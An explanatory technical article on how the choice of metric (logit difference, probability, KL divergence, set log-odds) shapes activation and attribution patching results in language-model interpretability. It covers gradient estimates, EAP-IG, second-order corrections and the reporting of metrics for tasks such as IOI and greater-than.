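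## How does the metric change gradient-based estimates of patching effects?

Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for every component, which is slow when patching each of the more than 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a faster substitute that estimates every effect at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

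The gradient of a metric with respect to an activation shows how fast the metric changes as the activation changes. Let a be an activation in the clean run and a′ its value in the corrupted run. In noising, the estimated effect on a metric M is

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a),

where the gradient ∇M comes from the clean run. If the activation rises by 0.5 and M falls by 3 for each unit of activation, the estimate is −1.5. As *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference.

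Exact patching compares the metric before and after the patch. Attribution patching estimates the change from the metric's slope before the patch, treating that slope as constant. If the metric is flat there, the scores are tiny even for patches that would change the output a lot.

### What each metric's gradient weights

All the metrics here except accuracy and rank vary smoothly with the logits, so each estimate is a weighted sum over tokens:

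estimated effect = Σ w(t) · Δz(t).

Here Δz(t) is the first-order estimate of the change in token t's logit, which is the same for every metric. Only the weight w(t), the metric's derivative with respect to that logit, depends on the metric.

The table uses the average IOI prompt, with a probability of 49% for "Mary" and 1.4% for "John", and a patch that raises only the "John" logit by 4. It assumes that the estimate of the logit change is exact.

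| Metric | Weight on "Mary" | Weight on "John" | Exact effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Log-probability | 0.51 | −0.014 | −0.56 | −0.056 |
| Probability | 0.25 | −0.007 | −0.21 | −0.027 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Exact patching would detect this component under all four metrics. The gradient of the probability gives an estimate of almost zero, because "John" has so little probability in the clean run that a small rise in its logit barely changes the metric. A large rise would change it, but the gradient reflects only the effect of small changes.

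With only two possible answers, the slope of the probability with respect to the logit difference is p(1 − p), which is the same for every component on a given prompt. Switching from logit difference to probability therefore keeps the order of components on each prompt but changes how much each prompt counts in an average. A prompt with p = 0.5 (slope 0.25) counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.99 (slope 0.0099). A component that matters mainly on factual prompts where p is close to 1 would get a low average score.

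For KL divergence from the clean run, the weight on each token is P(t) − P_clean(t), which is zero in the clean run because the two probabilities are equal. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, reach the same conclusion by noting that KL is never negative and equals zero in the unpatched run, so that run is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Any nonzero score would be a rounding error. They therefore used each task's own metric, such as logit difference, even though Conmy had recommended KL for exact patching in the ACDC study.

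### How integrated gradients repairs a flat starting point

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the problem by applying integrated gradients to edges, a method they called EAP-IG. Integrated gradients is an older method for finding which inputs matter to a network. It averages gradients from several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

1. Run the model on both prompts and record how much each component's output differs.
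2. Blend the two prompts' embeddings in m equal steps. With m = 5, the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean.
3. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient of the metric at the input of every component.
4. Average each component's gradients over the blends.
5. Score each edge by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the average gradient at the receiving component.

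Suppose only two answers are possible and one component accounts for the whole fall in the logit difference from 4 in the clean run to 0 in the corrupted run. Four evenly spaced blends give logit differences of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The slopes of the KL divergence at these points are −0.25, −0.10, −0.03 and 0, which average −0.095. Multiplying this average by the change in logit difference, −4, gives an estimate of 0.38. The exact divergence is 0.60, and the ordinary gradient estimate is 0.

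The estimate is too low because the blends include the clean end, where the slope is zero, but not the corrupted end, where it is steepest. Taking gradients at the midpoints of the four intervals instead would give 0.59. With a single step, EAP-IG uses only the clean input and is identical to ordinary attribution patching, so its KL scores would again be zero.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues scored every edge in GPT-2 small with ordinary edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP-IG and exact patching. They built circuits of increasing size from the edges with the largest absolute scores and measured each circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the full model. They used logit difference for three tasks and probability difference for the others, because those have several right answers.

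| Task | Example prompt | Metric | Result with the task's metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "John gave a bottle of milk to", after a clause that names Mary and John | Logit difference | EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6, while exact patching soon passed 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Logit difference | EAP and EAP-IG trailed exact patching slightly, up to 500 edges |
| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of" | Logit difference | EAP-IG beat EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
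| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | Probability difference | EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | Probability difference | EAP's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges |
| Category names | "diamonds, and other" | Probability difference | EAP fell far behind, and the gap grew with size |

EAP did worst on two of the tasks that used probability, as expected from vanishing gradients. But it also did badly on capitals, which used logit difference. Each task used only one of these two metrics, so the results can't separate the effect of the metric from the difficulty of the task. On verb agreement, EAP failed partly because it scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low and so left out an edge that any faithful circuit needs.

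The researchers also ran EAP-IG and exact patching with KL as the loss. On IOI, the large gap between the gradient method and exact patching appeared only with logit difference. This result fits poorly with the view that a metric with simpler gradients must give better circuits, and the researchers don't explain it.

On the hypernymy task, which tests category names, EAP-IG with KL reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, about 6% of the total. EAP reached only about half that faithfulness, and both versions of exact patching also did worse than EAP-IG with KL. This is a success for EAP-IG with KL but also a reason for suspicion, because the gradient method is meant to approximate exact patching. Hanna and colleagues warn that the KL circuit may have scored so well by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer. They didn't check which of these negative heads the circuit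 contained, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

EAP-IG was better than EAP at picking out the few dozen most important edges, which largely determine whether a small circuit works. Its scores also had a higher linear correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task. But its errors were only slightly smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with exact patching than EAP's did, so its advantage doesn't come from much more accurate estimates.

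The method also needed only three steps on the tasks tested, whereas integrated gradients typically takes 20 to 300. Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts worked about as well on every task except verb agreement. With KL, the clean prompt would contribute nothing to that average.

Later work changes where the gradients are computed. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line between the inputs with a path chosen using the gradients, to avoid flat regions. *Whose Effect Is It?* finds that estimates using gradients at the midpoint come close to the true effect of patching a whole state. In one symmetric case, using the gradient at the starting point instead gives an error about twice as large and opposite in sign.

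### Errors that come from the network

Logit difference avoids the nonlinearity of the final softmax, but the layers between the patch and the output are also nonlinear. Syed and colleagues used logit difference on the docstring task, and their estimated effects still matched the exact effects poorly (R² = 0.27).

Syed and colleagues concluded from the line of best fit, which had a slope of 0.53, that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. The slope is weak evidence for that, because an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and two sets of scores with that correlation and equal spread would give a slope of 0.52 without any systematic exaggeration. However, Syed and colleagues also traced the metric between the clean and corrupted activations for a few outlying edges, and confirmed that the metric's initial slope overstated the effect there.

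These poor estimates were still useful for finding circuits. EAP recovered the known edges better than ACDC on two of three tasks, and ACDC with KL did better on the third.

Attention also contains a softmax, which causes the same flatness inside the network. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two reasons that attribution patching misses important components: saturated attention, and cancellation between positive and negative contributions. An attention weight of 0.001 becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1,000), or 6.9, and the gradient at the starting point barely reflects this possible increase. No choice of output metric fixes this, but some methods change the backward pass instead. Relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses alongside EAP-IG, replaces the gradient with a signal whose total stays constant from layer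 to layer.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. Writing δ for a′ − a, the corrected estimate is

δ · ∇M + ½ · δᵀHδ,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. It describes how the slope itself changes. Computing all of H would be impractical, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly.

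They tested the correction with five metrics on 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M:

| Metric | Error before correction | Error after correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of the answer | 33.3% | 9.4% | 72% |
| Logit difference | 38.9% | 11.8% | 70% |
| Log-probability | 40.9% | 15.4% | 62% |
| Probability | 40.9% | 15.4% | 62% |
| Cross-entropy | 40.9% | 15.4% | 62% |

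Zhang and Wang attribute the larger reduction for the raw logit to the softmax, which adds curvature that a second-order term only partly captures. But the differences are modest, and the 95% intervals for the largest and smallest reductions overlap. The last three rows are also nearly the same result. Cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the right answer, and probability behaves almost identically when a patch barely changes the output, as is usual when patching one neuron.

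That makes this an easy test of the metric. The average IOI example above, where the "John" logit rises by 4, is harder. The correction would change the estimated effect on probability from −0.027 to −0.081, still far from the exact −0.21. It would raise the estimated KL divergence from 0 to 0.11, but the exact value is 0.50. So a second-order term gives KL a usable signal at the clean run, because KL is quadratic there, but it can badly underestimate large effects. Zhang and Wang did not include KL among their five metrics.

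For larger patches, the change can be split into several smaller steps, each corrected separately. The number of steps matters on some tasks. With log-probability as the metric on IOI in Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the average error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. In GPT-2 small, the error fell from 18% to 12% with one step and to 3% with five.

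Errors of this kind can change which heads a researcher would study. On IOI in GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also propose dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to flag unreliable scores. For this head the ratio was 1.32, above their suggested cut-off of 0.3.

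### When too few steps hide a result

A study of introspection shows how much the number of integration steps can matter with a KL loss. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) added small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and trained it to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences. Some of the trained models could accurately report the preferences they had learned, and others could not. The researchers wanted to know whether the accurate models used the same adapter weights for choosing and for reporting.

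One study scaled the adapters from off to on and measured KL divergence from the fully adapted model. It then used integrated gradients to score each part of the adapter on each task. With seven integration steps, the similarity between a model's two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

| Integration steps | Difference in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
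| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

With one step, the study's main finding would have been statistically indistinguishable from zero. Atkinson and colleagues used a similarity measure that ignores the overall scale of the scores, so the number of steps must have changed the estimated relative importance of different parts. KL's zero gradient did not directly cause the one-step result, because they took gradients at the midpoint of each step, which for a single step means with the adapters at half strength.

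Two and three steps gave identical results, which could easily have been mistaken for convergence. A better check is whether the scores add up to the total change in the loss as the adapters go from off to on, as they should in this setup. The study used only KL, so it doesn't show whether another metric would have needed fewer steps.

### Is KL the right target for gradients?

In *Beyond Patching*, from November 2026, Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to use KL as the target for EAP-IG. Like Conmy and colleagues, they point out that it needs no answer labels. They also argue that researchers typically judge circuits by KL divergence from the clean run, so using KL gradients optimizes the same quantity.

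The first reason is sound. The second depends on how researchers evaluate the circuit, and many don't use KL. Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness with each task's own metric, and Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses logit difference. *Beyond Patching* itself scores its circuits with differences in logits or probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues concede that KL loses information about direction, and cite the warning about negative heads on the category task. This objection is stronger for exact noising, where every KL effect is zero or positive, than for EAP-IG. At a blended input, the KL gradient weights each token's logit by P(t) − P_clean(t), which is negative for tokens less likely than in the clean run and positive for tokens more likely. If only "Mary" and "John" matter, the KL gradient is a negative multiple of the logit-difference gradient at every blend where "Mary" is less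 likely than in the clean run, so helpful and harmful edges get opposite signs. With a full vocabulary, other tokens also contribute, and the signs become harder to interpret.

On IOI, the choice of metric made little difference to which heads the gradient methods found. Zhang and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads with EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG with KL, and compared the rankings with the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. All three had an average precision between 0.86 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking gives about 0.18.

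## How should a metric be chosen and reported for a new task?

IOI is unusually convenient for measuring patching effects because it has two plausible answers, each is a single token, and the corrupted prompt supplies the alternative answer. A new task often lacks at least one of these features, so the researcher must decide what to compare before choosing a formula.

It helps to write down the claim the experiment is meant to support. "Head 9.9 makes the model prefer Mary to John" is about two answers, "These MLPs make the model choose a later year" is about a set of answers, and "This circuit does what GPT-2 does on these prompts" is about the whole output. The table gives a metric for each kind of claim and a check for the metric's usual failure.

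| Claim | Metric | How it can mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model prefers one answer to another | Logit difference | A patch that breaks the model can raise it, and it ignores all other tokens | Each answer's log-probability and their combined probability |
| The model favours a set of answers | Log-odds between the sets | An output that ignores the prompt can still be valid | Whether the output changes when the prompt does |
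| The whole output stays the same | KL divergence from the clean run | It has no direction, and unrelated tokens can dominate it | Logit difference, and agreement with the model's answers, including its mistakes |
| One component controls another | An internal quantity, such as an attention weight | The model may not use what the quantity measures | Logit difference in the same patched runs |

The rest of the procedure is mostly a matter of order:

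1. List the exact tokens that count as each answer.
2. Invent a few changes to the logits for which the right score is obvious, and compute the metric for them. Adding the same amount to every logit, for example, should always score zero.
3. Compute the metric on clean and corrupted prompts, and check that it tracks the behaviour in question.
4. Fix the metric, the second metric and the averaging rule, and only then start patching.

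The last step guards against choosing a metric because it gives the expected heatmap. Kadu and colleagues recommend recording whether each choice was made before or after looking at the data.

### Many valid answers

The greater-than task shows why it is useful to test a metric on invented changes to the logits. Zhang and Nanda's score for this task is the sum of the logits for valid endings minus the sum for invalid ones. The start year 1745 has 54 valid endings (46 to 99) but only 45 invalid ones (00 to 44), so adding c to every logit in the vocabulary changes the score by 9c, even though every probability stays the same.

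Centring the logits prevents this, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that the TransformerLens library does it by default. But a head that raises the logits of only the year tokens, valid and invalid alike, would still get credit.

Averaging over many start years removes most of the bias. For a start year ending in Y, the two sums differ by 99 − 2Y terms, which is positive for early years and negative for late ones. If the start years are spread evenly from 02 to 98, this difference averages −1. In a random sample of 300 prompts, the average would typically be within about 3 of that value, which is small compared with the average score of 49 for a head that adds 1 to every valid year. The bias is much more serious for a single prompt, or for a dataset with only one start year.

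There are three better ways to compare the sets. Here, V is the set of valid endings, I is the set of invalid ones, and P(V) and P(I) are their total probabilities.

- Mean logit difference: the mean logit over V minus the mean logit over I
- Probability difference: P(V) − P(I)
- Set log-odds: log P(V) − log P(I)

Suppose the years 46 to 65 have a logit of 3, the other valid and invalid years have a logit of 0, and the remaining tokens together hold 20% of the probability. Here is how each score responds when a patch changes some of the logits by 1:

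| Change | Summed logits | Mean logits | Probability difference | Set log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token up | +9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every valid and invalid year up | +9 | 0 | +0.09 | 0 |
| 46 to 65 up | +20 | +0.37 | +0.19 | +0.95 |
| 66 to 99 up | +34 | +0.63 | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| 00 to 44 down | +45 | +1.00 | +0.08 | +1.00 |

Mean logits pass the test with a constant, but they weight every year equally. A boost to the years 66 to 99 scores higher than a boost to 46 to 65, even though the years 46 to 65 hold 92% of the valid probability. Real models have a similar skew. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found that GPT-2 small's probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year. Mean logits do have the advantage of being nearly linear in the residual stream, so direct contributions still add up.

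A head also scores higher on probability difference if it makes years in general more likely. This is appropriate if the claim includes whether the model outputs a year at all, but not if it concerns only the choice between later and earlier years.

For that narrower claim, set log-odds are the best of the three. They extend the log-odds of a single answer to two sets, and equal the logit difference when each set has one token. A general preference for years cancels out, likelier years count for more, and the score has no upper limit. The score isn't linear in the logits, because it takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. When all years are equally likely, it equals log(54/45), or 0.18, instead of zero. This offset is the same in every run of a prompt, so it cancels out of the patching effect.

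*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin of this kind for a task where a model has to follow instructions despite a conflicting document. In one example, the instructions call for vegan cooking and the document is a tiramisu recipe with eggs. The margin is the log-probability score of the answers that follow the instructions minus that of the answers that follow the document.

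The sets of valid and invalid years need as much care as the formula. Zhang and Nanda left the start year, 45, out of both sets, while Hanna and colleagues counted it as invalid. That choice can matter because Hanna and colleagues found that attention heads in the circuit push up the start year more than any other token. This direct effect lowers the score if 45 is counted as invalid and doesn't change it if 45 is left out. The ending 00 is also awkward because GPT-2's tokenizer stores "1700" as one token. "00" therefore never follows "17" in ordinary text, yet a sum of logits gives it the same weight as any other year.

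A model that always answered "99" would do very well on all of these scores. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second metric, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. That model would score zero on it for nearly every start year. On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Their circuit had 72.7% and 8%, so it favoured valid years less than the full model did but separated the neighbouring years more sharply.

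### Answers longer than one token

A next-token metric cannot distinguish two answers that start with the same token. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 125 and 128 differ only in the third token, and a logit difference at the first token compares "1" with itself.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values off bar charts, scores whole answers instead. It feeds the model each answer token by token and adds up the log-probabilities:

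S(a) = Σ log P(a_t | prompt, a_1, …, a_{t−1}).

The metric is the original answer's score, S, minus the alternative's. Longer answers usually have lower scores, but every run uses the same two answers, so a fixed penalty for length cancels out of the patching effect.

Jiang and colleagues compared scoring by token, by short span and by full sequence on development data. For each model, they picked the option that best separated prompts with a helpful document from prompts with a conflicting one, and used it for all later patching. This is a sensible way to keep the patching results from influencing the choice. But the best option differed between models, so effect sizes may not be comparable across models.

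### Testing a metric before using it

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the circuits behind it in four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They adapted 100 numerical questions, each with nine answer options, and before each question they added a sentence about a slot machine that included a low or high number. In the control prompts, a string of X's replaced the number.

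Anchoring affects the model's whole distribution over the nine values, since a low anchor should lower the expected answer and a high one should raise it. For the circuit search, Owusu and colleagues used a simpler score, the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matched the anchor. They first checked that this score tracked the behaviour. It fell on average in all four models, for both low and high anchors, and they then correlated the size of the fall with the shift in the expected answer.

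| Model | Correlation, low anchors | Correlation, high anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The correlations above 0.7 support using the score, but the correlation of 0.18 does not, because there the score is a poor guide to which questions had the strongest anchoring. This problem did not show up in the circuit search. For high anchors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits had a CPR of 0.953, almost as high as the 0.971 in the base model. Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the score, so it can be high even when the score is a poor measure of the behaviour. Owusu and colleagues warn that KL divergence or the shift in the expected answer might highlight other parts of the model.

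They also tested the task with different numbers of answer options. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shifted in the expected direction for both anchors on only 2% of questions with two options, compared with 66% with nine. With two options, this model would have shown almost no anchoring to trace, even though logit difference would have looked like the obvious metric.

### The largest logit as the comparison

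When a task has no obvious alternative answer, a researcher can compare the correct token's logit with the largest logit. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Failure by Interference*, where models had to close the brackets in lines of Python such as "print(str(str(454". The tokenizers they studied have a separate token for each run of one to four closing brackets. To evaluate a circuit, they divided the correct token's logit by the largest logit and rescaled the result by the gap between the full model and the corrupted run. They counted a circuit as faithful if its average score was at least 0.9.

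This score needs no chosen alternative, and it falls if any token overtakes the right one. But it stops rising once the right token is on top, so it can't distinguish a narrow lead from a wide one. The threshold is also looser than it sounds. Suppose the largest logit is 20 in every run, and the correct token's logit is 20 in the full model, 16 in the corrupted run and 19.6 in the circuit. The ratios are 1, 0.8 and 0.98, which gives

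(0.98 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.9.

The circuit counts as faithful on this prompt even though it gives the wrong answer. Reporting its accuracy as well would reveal the problem.

The ratio also fails the test of adding a constant to every logit. A correct logit of 18 and a largest logit of 20 give a ratio of 0.90, but adding 80 to both gives 98/100, or 0.98. The rescaling cancels this change when the model is right and the largest logit is the same in all three runs, but not in general.

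Rai and colleagues ranked the heads with a different score, a noising version of the relative probability changes that Stolfo and colleagues had used for arithmetic. They then tried to improve the models by amplifying the top heads. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy was near 100% when they amplified ten heads chosen for their direct effect on the output. It fell to 4% when they also amplified five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions in the prompt. A high patching score is evidence that the behaviour depends on a head, but not that strengthening the head would improve accuracy.

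### Internal quantities as metrics

Some claims are about a step inside the model. For example, the S-inhibition heads are supposed to steer the name movers away from "John". The most direct test is to patch an S-inhibition head and measure a name mover's attention to "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda suggest this for finding the part of a circuit that controls the name movers. Logit difference is less direct because it also reflects how all later components, such as backup heads, respond to the patch.

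An internal metric can also explain an output result. For example, restoring the S-inhibition heads worked much better after a name swap than after noise. This may be because, as Zhang and Nanda found, restoring these heads brought the name movers' attention close to normal only in the swapped prompt.

Attention weights, like answer probabilities, change little near 0 and 1 even when the scores behind them shift, so comparing the attention scores before the softmax is safer. The weights also don't show what information a head copies from the position it attends to, because the value vectors carry that information. Jiang and colleagues patched the weights and value vectors separately from runs with a helpful document into runs with a conflicting one. In four models, the value vectors accounted for 65–83% of the improvement from patching the whole attention contribution, and the weights for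 only 9–15%, so measuring the weights alone would have missed most of the effect.

Other options are the activation of an important neuron and the projection of the residual stream onto a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a sentence's sentiment, from a model's activations. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction, and the projection measures how far an activation extends along it. This lets a researcher measure an effect in the middle of the network, before any answer has formed. But the probe may detect information that the model never uses, in which case a patch can change the projection without affecting the output.

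A reward model outputs a single number that rates a whole response. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying these models, computes this score by projecting the model's final state onto a learned direction. The patching effect is the change in the score. Dividing this change by the original gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses gives 1 if the patch removes the preference completely.

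### What to report

A paper should give the formula for its metric, because the name is not enough to reproduce it. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks, introduced a log odds-ratio that compares two answers to the same prompt. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* uses the same name for a metric that compares one answer across two prompts. The sign of a score can also vary. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, the printed formulas give a fully restored run a score of 1 for the clean answer's log-probability and −1 for the corrupted answer's. Without the formula, a reader would probably think −1 meant the patch was harmful.

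A complete entry for one head in a denoising experiment on IOI might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that every prompt gives the same results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Formula | LD = z(Mary) − z(John) at the last position; effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) |
| Alternative answer | "John", the correct answer to the corrupted prompt |
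| Raw logit differences | Clean 4.0, corrupted −4.0, patched −2.4 |
| Effect | 0.20 |
| Change in each answer's centred logit | "Mary" +0.2, "John" −1.4 |
| Averaging | Mean effect over 500 prompts divided by the mean gap |
| Second metric | Probability of "Mary": clean 49%, corrupted 0.9%, patched 1.7% |

The head closes 20% of the gap in logit difference but only 2% of the gap in probability. The two results differ because the head mostly suppresses "John", and most of the freed probability goes to words other than "Mary". Readers can see this from the separate logits, but not from the effect of 0.20 alone.

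Raw values also let readers judge a normalized score. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models pick the largest of several numbers, the average gap is 10 to 13 logits, so a score of 0.1 represents a change of about one logit. The study uses the same pair of tokens in all three runs and averages the score over individual examples. It also checks whether the patched model gives the expected answer. Where the model almost never does, the study interprets the score only as a change in the logit difference.

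The same difference can look larger or smaller depending on the denominator. Kadu and colleagues tested whether changing an S-inhibition head alters a name mover's effect on the logit difference. In the median run, the effect differed by 0.007 logits. That is 2.6% of the head's typical effect but 0.4% of the range of effects they produced, which included effects from patches stronger than a real prompt would cause. The largest difference within a run was typically 17% of the head's typical effect. They report all these figures. They also call their comparison with control heads unresolved because most control effects were too close to rounding error.

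Clipping scores before averaging them can also hide overshoot. Owusu and colleagues clipped faithfulness scores to between 0 and 1, then averaged them over circuit sizes. One circuit from base Qwen scored 1.86 when they transferred it to the instruction-tuned model, but the clipped average counts it as 1, a perfect match. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* leaves its scores unclipped and reports that no example had a gap below 0.000001. That rules out division by zero, but a small denominator can still produce a score large enough to dominate the average.

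For circuits, the report should also state which edges stayed active. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing edge of the components involved than when they kept only the selected edges.

Several studies pair a continuous score with a check on the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports how often a patch changes the top token, and *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* reports whether the correct option ranks first. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping results in one large table, with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each metric. Plotting one column against another shows which components the metrics disagree on. A paper can list these components by name, as Zhang and Nanda did for the heads they detected with each metric.
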